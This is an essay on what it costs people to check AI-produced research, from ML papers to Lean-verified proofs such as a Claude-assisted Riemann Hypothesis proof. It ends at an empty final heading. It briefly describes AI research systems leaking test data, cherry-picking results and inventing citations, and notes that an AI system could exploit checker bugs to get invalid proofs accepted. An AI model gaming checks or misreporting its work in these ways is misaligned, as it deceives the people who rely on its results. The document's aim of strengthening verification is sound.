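# What It Costs People to Check Different Kinds of Research Output

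## What it costs to check a research result

The verification cost of a research result is the expert time, plus any machine time, that someone needs to reach a stated confidence that the result is right. The generation cost is the time and money that went into producing it. Either can be much larger than the other. A program can check some outputs in a second, while others take a specialist days, and a research paper usually contains both kinds.

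In this imagined example, an AI system wrote an entire machine-learning paper. The system trained a small language model on school mathematics problems, with easy ones first and hard ones last. The model solved 64.0% of a public benchmark (a fixed set of 1,000 test problems), averaged over five training runs. The baseline, the existing method used for comparison, was the same model trained on the same problems in random order, and it solved 61.2%. The code and logs are public. In its last paragraph, the paper concludes that ordering the training data improves mathematical reasoning in language models.

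A reader who wants to rely on that conclusion has to trust five separate things:

- The code. Does it carry out the method in the text, easy problems first?
- The reported numbers. Did 64.0 and 61.2 actually come out of that code?
- The comparison. If the system tried twenty learning rates for its own method and only one for the baseline, the gap of 2.8 points may come from the tuning.
- The design. Could the experiment have shown the method failing?
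- The conclusion. Does a gain on school problems, with one small model, amount to better mathematical reasoning in language models?

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, the reported numbers can match the code's output even though the code trained on the test problems. This is data leakage, where information from the test data reaches the model or the analyst before the test. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) lists it as one of four faults in AI systems that run research on their own. The other three are a badly chosen benchmark, misuse of metrics (reporting whichever measure looks best) and post-hoc selection, where the system tries several options, such as eight orderings, and reports only the best one. All four are hard to see in the finished text.

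Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, describe a system that wrote 166 complete machine-learning papers in 417 hours, or about seventeen days, for about $186,000, roughly $1,120 each. They then recruited volunteer reviewers, gave them the code, logs and raw outputs, and required them to look for eight kinds of fault, including invented citations, unverifiable results and made-up baselines. In a little over three weeks, longer than the system took to write the papers, 55 reviewers wrote 282 usable reviews, but 26 papers got none. Reviewers picked their own papers, so some of the 26 may have had unappealing topics.

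### Hours to a stated confidence

The number of hours spent checking a document means little unless we also know how confident the reader was afterwards. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how likely a document is to be free of false claims after a reader checks a few claims at random and finds nothing wrong. In its example, the document contains either no false claims or exactly two, and the reader starts out thinking these equally likely.

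If it is not clean, both false claims must have escaped. With 10 claims and 5 checks, that happens with probability (5/10) × (4/9), about 0.22. Bayes' rule then lifts the reader's confidence from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22), about 0.82. With 80 claims and still only 5 checks, the two false claims escape with probability 0.88, and confidence barely moves, to 0.53. Holding the confidence steady means checking far more:

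| Claims in the document | Confidence after 5 clean checks | Checks needed for 0.8 | Checks needed for 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 80 | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

If each check took an expert twenty minutes (an illustrative figure), reaching 0.8 confidence would take under two hours for the short document and more than thirteen for the long one. Reaching 0.9 would add more than four hours for the long document.

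The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that the reader samples claims at random, never misjudges one, and cares equally about all of them. Bańka and Chudziak also tested it on documents they assembled from claims with known labels, but those tests kept the same assumptions, so the close match mostly confirms the arithmetic. A real expert does better than random by going straight to the suspicious parts, but also makes mistakes. Errors in a real paper also come in clusters. In the imagined paper, for example, one leaked test set makes every accuracy figure unreliable.

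Rejecting a paper also tends to take less work than vouching for it, because one serious flaw is enough to reject it, while vouching for it requires checking the whole paper. The FARS reviews are consistent with this, though they show only a correlation in one set of mostly weak papers. Reviewers rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, and Tang and colleagues found that it averaged 4.30 on papers with the lowest overall rating and 3.46 on papers with the highest rating given.

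The time needed to check a claim depends on who checks it. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, observe that an expert may assess in minutes a claim that takes a novice days, and that a researcher from another field may be unable to assess it at all. They also warn against judging the work by the length of the output, because a brief answer can contain one assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long survey of familiar material may be quick to check. Their paper is a commentary and contains no timings, but it seems right that an estimate of verification effort should specify the kind of checker as well as the level of confidence.

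Machine time is best counted separately from human time. Retraining the imagined model ten times, five runs for each method, might occupy a graphics processor for a weekend but a person for only ten minutes. More money buys more processors fairly quickly, but more specialists far more slowly. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model on this difference. In it, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. They suggest that this explains why the first widely adopted AI systems produced chat, images and short bursts of code, all of which people can verify in seconds. This is an interpretation of the market, not a measurement, and it seems to overstate how quickly people can verify chat. In a few seconds a person can see that an answer is fluent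 and on topic, but that does not show that it is true.

Checking a claim also differs from understanding it. Celik and Al-Hashimi discuss OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A program can establish that a proof follows from its formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind and what the result contributes to mathematics. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, separate three questions that a single rating would combine: what a paper argues, whether its evidence supports it, and whether it is useful to anyone. A paper can be clear but wrong, or correct but unimportant. Strictly, verification cost covers only the work of checking whether the evidence supports the argument, although a checker has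 to follow the argument well enough to know what needs checking.

### Why some results are cheap to check

Some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification (*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, 2025), and his simplest example is sudoku. Someone solving a hard grid has to try candidates and backtrack when they fail, while someone checking a finished grid only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes holds the digits 1 to 9. That takes 27 quick inspections and no knowledge of how the grid was solved.

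Checking a result can be as hard as producing it, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence (Wei's example is "Eat only bison and broccoli"), but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

One of his other examples is less convincing. He writes that building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but that any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can verify that the pages load and the photographs appear, but it is much harder to check whether the site keeps passwords safe or behaves properly on inputs the layperson never tried. The asymmetry between building and checking therefore depends on the claim being checked, and claims about the same output can differ greatly in how hard they are to check.

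A claim is easy to check when it is precise, people agree on what would settle it, the test is fast, and the tester needs little background. The imagined paper's claim that the five logged accuracies average 64.0 meets all four conditions. Testing it takes a second and requires no knowledge of language models or the rest of the literature. The claim that ordering the data improves mathematical reasoning meets none of the conditions. "Mathematical reasoning" has no single agreed measure, and specialists could disagree about how many models and problem sets would be enough. Every further test requires more training runs, and interpreting the result takes a good deal of background knowledge about what else could produce a gain of this size.

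Wei gives a similar list to explain which tasks developers can most easily train AI systems to do. These tasks have an objective truth, and developers can check a solution in seconds, check many at once, and rank solutions by how good they are. Solutions that pass the check are also likely to be good. Ranking matters for training but hardly at all to a reader who only wants to know whether a result is right. The close link between passing and quality matters a great deal for both, because a test of the wrong thing is nearly useless even if it is fast and everyone agrees on its result.

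A claim is machine-checkable when a program can accept or reject it without human judgement once somebody has stated it precisely. Stating it precisely takes human work, and often somebody has to build the checker too. Wei treats this as an opportunity, because work on the task in advance can make every later check easier. Marking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and a good set of test cases lets people find out whether a program works without reading it line by line.

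So the time spent setting up a check should be recorded separately from the time spent on each output. Suppose an expert takes 20 hours to write the tests and then five minutes to check each program. Checking one program takes just over 20 hours, but checking 200 takes an average of 11 minutes each, six of them for set-up. The same check can therefore take too long to be worthwhile for one paper but be practical for a system that produces hundreds of similar ones, provided the outputs are similar enough to share a test.

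### Where a reader's time goes

Machines can't check most of a paper, so a person has to work through it. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) divides this work into several tasks. The reader identifies the central claims and finds the evidence for each, then recovers the assumptions, including unstated ones, and checks that the evidence supports the claims. The reader also judges whether the methods suit the problem and keeps track of limitations and contradictions that qualify the result.

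In the imagined paper, finding the central claim takes a minute because it is in the abstract. Recovering the assumptions takes longer because the author may not have mentioned any of them. The argument depends on both methods having been tuned equally, on the test problems being absent from the training data, and on there being a workable way to decide which problems are "easy".

Ma also splits what reviewers judge into novelty (whether the field already knew the result), significance (whether it matters, and to whom) and validity (whether the evidence, methods and reasoning support the claims). A reviewer who knows the field can often form a first view of novelty and significance from the abstract and a figure. Judging validity requires following the whole chain of reasoning, and Ma argues that this is often where most of the effort goes. All five items on the imagined paper's list are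 questions of validity, and they would need answers even if the field already knew the result.

Part of the expense, on this account, comes from the form of the paper. An author has in mind something like a network of claims, evidence and assumptions, and flattens it into prose that reads well from beginning to end. The reader has to rebuild the network. With an AI-written paper there may be nothing to rebuild, since a system can produce the prose without anyone ever having worked out the structure underneath. (Ma's remedy is for authors to publish that structure alongside the paper.)

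The author organises the argument only once, but each reviewer, and each later researcher who wants to build on the result, has to reconstruct it separately. If a careful check of validity took six hours, three reviewers and twenty later users would spend 138 hours on one paper, mostly repeating each other's work. Few later users check that carefully. They rely on the reviewers, which saves a lot of time but works only as well as the reviewing did. Ma adds that, for science as a whole, the effort of checking each paper multiplied by the number of papers has to stay within the capacity of the people available.

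Ma argues this without reporting any timings, and anticipates the objection that only reproducing the work can truly check its validity. Ma replies that empirical reproduction needs separate treatment, but that many known faults in AI-generated manuscripts, such as citations to nonexistent papers, are broken links between claims and evidence that a reader can find without running anything. In the imagined paper, careful reading could expose a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, but it would not reveal that the system had made up the 64.0.

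### What a passed check supports

Reproducing a result means getting the reported numbers again from the same data and code. Replicating it means testing the same claim with new data or a new experiment. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes the same distinction and notes that scientific disciplines use the two words in different and sometimes contradictory ways.

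To reproduce the imagined paper, a checker downloads the code and data, runs them, and checks whether the results are again 64.0 and 61.2. For purely computational results, the National Academies expect near bitwise agreement in many cases, meaning the output files match almost digit for digit. To replicate the paper, a checker might write new test problems and train a different model. If the gain is then 1.1 points instead of 2.8, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the result replicated. The National Academies suggest that the best answer may be the degree to which one result replicates another.

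Computer scientists often define these terms differently. The definitions used by the ACM, the main professional society in computing, depend on who made the materials, as *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) explains. Reproducibility means that an independent group gets the same result with the author's own code and other artifacts, and replicability means that it does so with artifacts it developed completely independently. Rewriting the imagined method from its description and running it on the same public benchmark comes close to replication in the ACM's sense, but it isn't replication in the National Academies' sense because it involves no new data. Studies that use commercial language models can fall outside both ACM categories, because the company may change the model between the original study and the repeat.

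A third kind of repeat keeps the data and changes the analysis. The Center for Open Science calls this robustness in its 2026 account of SCORE, a programme that evaluated 3,900 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Reproducibility, robustness and replicability were only modestly correlated with one another. Those fields are quite different from machine learning, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a result that passes one check would pass the others.

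A useful account of any check therefore has four items: the expert hours, the machine time, what a pass establishes and what it leaves open. Zong and Zhang propose something close to this for the last two, a ladder of checks in which each rung carries the statement that it supports. Running an author's code, for instance, supports "The supplied artifact produces these outputs" and nothing grander. Applied to the imagined paper, those two items look like this:

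| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recompute the averages from the logs | The table matches the logs | Whether the logs came from the method in the text |
| Retrain both models with the released code and data | The code and data yield the reported numbers | Whether the baseline had equal tuning, and whether test problems leaked into training |
| Test the method on new problems with another model | The gain appears in a second setting | Whether it appears in others, and whether "reasoning" is the right name for it |

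The hours and the machine time have to come from people who have carried out such checks and kept a record of the time.

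## Checking a mathematical proof

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. The journal *Annals of Mathematics* had twelve referees check it. After four years they said they were 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, but the argument continued. Hales decided that only a machine could settle it, and in January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to write out the entire proof in a form that a program could check. The project finished in August 2014.

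Mathematicians can check a proof in two ways. Specialists can read it in prose, or somebody can write it as a formal proof so that a program can check every step. Writing formal proofs used to be so slow that few people did it. AI systems have made it fast, and some proofs now take less time to formalize and check than a journal needs to find a referee. A person still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

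### The steps of a formal check

Leonardo de Moura created Lean, the language of the formal proofs discussed below, in 2013. He was then at Microsoft, where researchers used such tools to show that software had no bugs, as he told Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. Mathematicians took it up and built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. A very short Lean proof looks like this:

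```
theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The part after it is the proof, which here just cites a theorem already in the library. Real proofs are much longer and full of shortcuts. Lean uses a large program called the elaborator to expand the shortcuts into a minimal logical language, then a small program called the kernel to check the expanded proof step by step. If the elaborator garbles a proof, the kernel should reject it, so a reader mainly has to trust the kernel.

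On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, published four questions to ask about any proof described as "verified in Lean". According to Xataka, the questions are whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Answering them takes about six steps.

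1. Read the statement. A person reads the theorem as it stands in Lean, then the definitions it uses, then the definitions behind those, until everything left is in a library that the reader trusts.
2. List the axioms, which are the things the proof assumes. Mathlib rests on three: `propext` (two statements that imply each other count as equal), `Classical.choice` (one may pick an element from any collection that is not empty) and `Quot.sound` (a rule for treating equivalent objects as one object). The command `#print axioms` shows everything that a theorem depends on, so an extra assumption stands out.
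3. Look for gaps. Writing `sorry` makes Lean accept a step without proof. This is handy while the author is still working, but it also lets through everything built on that step. Another shortcut, `native_decide`, hands part of the check to Lean's compiler, which adds to the code that the reader has to trust.
4. Run the kernel on the whole proof.
5. Run independent checkers. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. These checkers can read an export of the proof, a plain data file, so no code hidden in the author's files can run and interfere.
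6. Compare the proved statement with a trusted one. The checker writes the desired theorem in a separate file, with `sorry` where the proof would go. Comparator, a tool from the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, then tests whether the author has proved that theorem and not a different one.

The trusted file in the last step can be tiny. For the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem list at AIM, the American Institute of Mathematics, has a single line of Lean, because Mathlib already contains the definition:

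```
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

Mathematicians discussing the format in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* argued for files like this one that import nothing beyond Mathlib, so that anyone can see what has to be proved without reading the author's own definitions.

Programs do steps 2 to 5 with little help. People have to read the statement, write or choose the trusted version, and judge any axiom beyond the usual three. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, people likewise review new problems carefully before they enter the benchmark, and Comparator checks the submitted solutions automatically.

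A checker can reject a bad proof very early. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), Buzzard recalls rejecting a much-discussed claim about the Navier–Stokes problem on the first day, when the claimant posted Lean code that did not compile.

### A proof with 17 million lines

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part above 1, the function is the infinite sum

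ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which they call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero has real part exactly 1/2. If so, the prime numbers stay close to their average distribution, and many results in number theory depend on this.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page note and the proof in Lean, but no conventional paper. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the code had 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge also mentioned 250,000 pages of prose, and several outlets repeated the figure. Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) reports that three days later he called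 the page count a joke and conceded that the code contained a lot of superfluous material.

A human needed to read almost none of those lines except the statement, which was short because Alpöge had used the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, other than 1 and the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a conventional value at 1, where it really has none. A reader who knows this can confirm the line in a few minutes. Checking the underlying definition of the zeta function takes longer, but Loeffler and Stoll had already described that part of Mathlib in a published paper, and the work does not have to start again for each new proof.

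Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran the machine checks and kept a public log. HeadTopics, ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) report these results from it, as of 22 November:

| Check | What it guards against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compile every file | Broken or missing code | All 175,187 compiled without errors |
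| Rebuild on an isolated machine with no network | Anything brought in from outside | The same proof file, byte for byte (over 61.5 billion bytes) |
| List the axioms | Hidden assumptions | Only the three standard ones |
| Run nanoda, a checker written in Rust | Bugs in Lean's own kernel | Accepted the full export in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| Run con-leche, another separate checker | The same | Accepted the full export in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
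| Run lean4lean, a third | The same | Accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
| Compare statements | Proof of a different theorem | All five main theorems matched |

The machine time is small for a proof of this size, though the elapsed minutes understate it. Xataka notes that nanoda ran on 80 threads at once. If all of them were busy throughout, a single thread would take about 37 hours to do the same job.

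A reader therefore had to check five statements to be confident in the 17 million lines. One is the Riemann Hypothesis. Others extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and which number theorists use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. As menow.fr points out, the checks do not cover every kind of L-function, so a headline that Alpöge proved every generalised version would be an overstatement.

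Sutherland also tested the formal statement by looking at whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. If the formal statement were subtly wrong, some of these would probably not follow from it. This check is useful for any theorem with well-known consequences, but a brand-new theorem may not have any.

On 21 November, a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly certified both the theorem's statement and its proof. Mint (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Dozens of people compiled the code, so the day of elapsed time does not equal one person's working day. However, most of that work repeated what a machine had done elsewhere. Their work would have been harder if the theorem's statement had needed new definitions.

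*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that two further runs, a check of the full export by Lean's official kernel and an end-to-end check, were unfinished on 22 November. The same kernel had already accepted every file separately. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a shorter proof of the same five statements, about 76,000 lines long. If it is valid, the theorem is true even if the longer proof fails, so the unfinished runs mattered much less. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, announced the next day that he had finished checking the shorter proof, and Sutherland's checks of it also came out well.

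### After the kernel accepts it

Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything being amiss was "approximately zero", according to Xataka. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, agreed that the proof was very likely correct, but added that no human yet understood it. A kernel shows only whether a proof is correct, while mathematicians who referee a prose proof also learn how it works and often gain methods for other problems.

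HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects mathematicians working together could get the proof into a readable form of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000. This work has begun, and Rubinstein has set out the main argument in 15 steps, which connect the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by very high powers but cannot be very large, and to use the tension between these two constraints. Rubinstein's longer draft had 265 pages by 22 November and still lacked several intermediate proofs.

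By the beginning of December there were also two much longer expositions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI systems did much of the writing, and no independent person had reviewed either in full. The formal proof had passed its checks, but the explanations people would read were ordinary prose proofs that somebody still had to check in the usual way.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, listed the problem as "Unsolved" on 22 November. According to unwire.hk's summary of the institute's rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians worldwide must generally accept it. The rules allow for readers finding errors slowly. They also give people time to understand the proof, which is arguably now the better reason to keep them.

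### How a checked proof can miss

Suppose an author defines a function named `zeta` that equals 1 everywhere. It has no zeros, so it is true that every nontrivial zero of `zeta` has real part 1/2. The proof takes one line and any kernel will accept it, but it has nothing to do with the Riemann Hypothesis. A person who read only the final theorem and skipped the definitions would miss this. Comparator would catch it, because the trusted file uses Mathlib's zeta function and the author's file does not.

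Honest authors can go wrong in less obvious ways. Lean gives 3 − 5 the value 0 when it treats the numbers as natural numbers, because −2 is not a natural number. The statement "a − b is never less than 0" is then true in Lean and false in ordinary arithmetic. This is a problem of statement faithfulness, which is whether the formal statement means what people take the theorem to mean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the formal statement as a translation, which a person has to read. Lean gives no error message when the translation is wrong.

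Comparator cannot catch a mistake in the trusted statement. It compares two pieces of Lean, so somebody must already have checked the trusted one against the mathematics. Many people had looked at the Lean definition of the Riemann Hypothesis before anyone had a proof that depended on it, and none of them had a reason to make it easier to prove. A statement deserves more suspicion if an author writes it at the same time as the proof.

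Added axioms are a different problem, because they may be legitimate. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider class, the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number systems. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiled and that it used three declared axioms from outside Lean. These stand for published theorems that nobody had yet proved in Lean. Root.cz reports that somebody still had to confirm that each axiom matches the published theorem exactly. If an axiom is even slightly stronger than the theorem, for instance because it leaves out a condition, the extension could rest on something false. A person checking the extension therefore has to read three more statements than for the original result, and needs to know the papers they came from.

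#### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A kernel can also have bugs, and in July 2026 somebody exploited one. The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved or disproved it.

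On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean that contained no `sorry` but was not a valid proof. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account of the bug. The file exploited how the kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. In one situation involving these types, the kernel skipped a required check. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan cut the file down to a short proof of False, the statement that can never be true. Since anything follows from False, the same trick could have "proved" any theorem. The developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

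The bug also got past Comparator. According to Lean's release notes (2026), nanoda did not have the bug, but a single file could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Kumar had demonstrated this with a bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* argues that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. An honest mistake is close to impossible to miss this way, since it would have to hit a different flaw in each program. Using several checkers is less reassuring if whoever wrote the proof was searching for flaws, or if an AI system was producing whatever the checker would accept. AI systems are good at finding such flaws. A week before fixing the Collatz bug, Lean's developers fixed another bug that Patrick Hulin had found with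 the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026) for the version with the earlier fix.

The people who checked the Riemann proof had stronger protection against bugs in the checker. Mint reports that two of their checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This guarantee still relies on the program that checked those formal proofs and on the computer that runs it, but it does not depend on luck about which bugs the Riemann proof ran into. After July, Lean's notes also gave a reason to run an external checker alongside Comparator, because some of the kernel bugs affected Comparator when it ran alone.

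#### A certificate for a different proof

OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026 as a paper with an accompanying Lean proof. Members of the Lean community ran the proof through checkers they had built, and de Moura says it passed. Superinteressante notes that mathematicians were still discussing whether the result answers the original question, which a checker cannot determine.

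On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study showing that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code represents a solution, but not the one the paper describes. OpenAI replied that its models might have produced two distinct proofs.

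If Hansen is right, the theorem is proved but the paper is still unchecked. This matters to a mathematician who spends a month on the paper believing that a machine has checked each step, or who borrows a lemma (an intermediate result) from page 40 that may not be in the Lean code. A Lean proof verifies only the statements in its own code, so anyone who wants a certified paper has to match the paper to the code lemma by lemma, which people rarely plan for.

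### Proofs in prose

Most mathematics is still written in prose, so a referee has to check that each step follows and fill in what the author left out. A single gap in a necessary step leaves the theorem unproved. Spot checks are therefore weak evidence that a long proof is correct, just as finding no errors in five claims is weak evidence that a document with 80 claims is accurate.

Even an expert can miss a mistake when reading a proof. In an essay that skybrian reposted, a mathematician describes reading a PDF written by a language model without noticing that its description of a standard construction was wrong. An AI system found the error and proved that the argument failed. He corrected the text, and the result still held. The error was in a routine passage, where a reader who knows the material tends to see what should be there.

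First Proof, in February 2026, showed that judgements about a proof written in prose can change. Mathematicians posed ten research questions that they had answered but not published, so that AI systems could not have seen the solutions. OpenAI at first believed that its answer to the second question was likely to be correct, but changed its mind after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians examined the argument. Conditions for checking were favourable, since specialists already knew the answers, there were only ten questions, and the exercise received close attention.

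The volume has grown a great deal since then. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by one of its models, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. It later withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14. Those 17 are 2.4% of the release, but this counts only the problems somebody noticed, and the true error rate could be much higher. If refereeing one manuscript took a specialist 20 hours (an illustrative figure, and a low one for a hard paper), refereeing all 722 would take 14,440 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. It would also take more than one specialist, because the papers cover many fields.

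Unclear writing makes proofs even harder to check. Mathematicians at a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October complained that AI laboratories had flooded the field with papers that are almost impenetrable to people. A referee usually relies on the author to explain which step is hard and why the obvious approach fails. Without that explanation, the referee has to read every page with the same care.

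Keeping a proof private slows checking further. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced of it before releasing it. Until they release it, only those five people can review it.

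A human proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the closest thing to a direct comparison. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft without AI assistance and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Understanding AI reports that those mathematicians were still working through it after the Lean communities had certified Alpöge's proof in a day. The comparison slightly exaggerates how long a prose proof takes to check, because Masullo had not finished writing. But a finished draft of that length would also take months to check, and the Kepler referees had four years.

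To check the ten results OpenAI released in August 2026, a person could read 249 pages of prose, or rely on the Lean proofs and read only about a dozen formal statements. If each page took half an hour, the prose would take nearly 125 hours. If each statement and its definitions took half an hour, the statements would take about six hours. These times are assumptions, and a statement with unfamiliar definitions could take a whole afternoon. Even so, the person checking the statements would probably finish within a week, and would know with more certainty whether the theorems hold.

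### The price of translation

Checking a proof in Lean saves work overall only if the Lean proof is easy to produce, and until recently it was not. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes several days or even weeks, even when the library already has all the concepts it needs. A specialist could referee that page quickly, so formalising a proof made sense only if the proof was extremely important or nobody could referee it.

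Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had a proof of the second kind. In 2020 he asked the Lean community to check a theorem by himself and Dustin Clausen because he was not entirely sure of it. Buzzard breaks down the work in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025). The written proof reduced the theorem, in fewer than ten lines, to a concrete statement about undergraduate-level objects, then proved that statement in about eight pages. The community formalised the eight pages in six months, but the reduction took more than a year because it relied on objects that Mathlib did not yet contain. News reports usually give six months as the time for the whole check.

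AI systems have since changed the figures:

| What was translated | Who did the work | Elapsed time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kepler conjecture | Hales's Flyspeck project | 2003 to 2014 |
| Eight pages of the Clausen–Scholze proof | The Lean community | Six months |
| The remaining ten lines | The Lean community | Over a year |
| A 12-page counterexample, July 2026 | An AI model | Four hours |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026 | An AI system | 11 days |

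Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard had a five-year project to formalise its proof. De Moura recalls laughing in April 2026 when somebody asked whether AI would help, and that an AI system formalised the proof a few months later. The 12-page counterexample comes from the essay that skybrian reposted. The essay's author had told a colleague that he would not read informal mathematics written by AI and asked for the whole counterexample in Lean, which arrived the same day.

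These are elapsed times, and they leave out the cost of running the models and the human work around the translation, which varies a lot between projects. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a mathematician describes finishing the ordinary mathematics for Problem 707, one of the many questions Paul Erdős posed, and then using ChatGPT to write the Lean proof. Someone who has done the mathematics knows the argument and can see whether the formal statement matches it. If only an AI system has worked through the proof, a person has to check the statement without that knowledge.

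Translating OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into Lean reportedly took 17 hours. According to ENTER.CO, finding the solution reportedly cost $15 million and involved 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. Translation is a minor expense by comparison, and a company that can afford to find such a proof can afford to formalise it. Given Hansen's findings, though, the translation seems to have verified the theorem but not the paper's proof of it. A faithful translation, in which each lemma in the code matches one in the text, might well take longer.

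It therefore seems reasonable for a mathematician to refuse to referee a long AI-written proof until its producer supplies a Lean version. According to de Moura, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, already asks people who send him a claimed proof to check it in Lean first. Reading is still quicker for a short proof by a careful colleague, and the reader learns something from it.

People can also use both routes at once. For an earlier result of Claude's about the zeta function, Anthropic had two of its mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, study the work and its relation to previous results, while another employee produced a Lean proof with Claude that passed Comparator. The mathematicians then didn't need to look for algebra mistakes and could spend their time on what was new in the result and how it worked. Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician whom Quanta Magazine interviewed about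 an earlier proof of Alpöge's, described a similar situation. He said the formal version was making the community confident that the statement was true, but the work of understanding the proof and connecting it with the formal one had only just begun.

Easy translation into formal language helps least when the library has few of the definitions a proof needs. The Riemann Hypothesis was unusually easy to check because Mathlib already had the zeta function, and people had studied the definition for years before anyone needed it. Lean's leaderboard is for problems that mostly use existing definitions, with perhaps a page of extra set-up. A formal version of the Yang–Mills result would need much more set-up, starting with a definition of what it means for a quantum field theory to exist. An AI system could write that definition in minutes, but specialists would then have to agree that it captures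 what physicists and mathematicians mean, which could take them longer than the proof took to check.

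## Checking code that passes its tests

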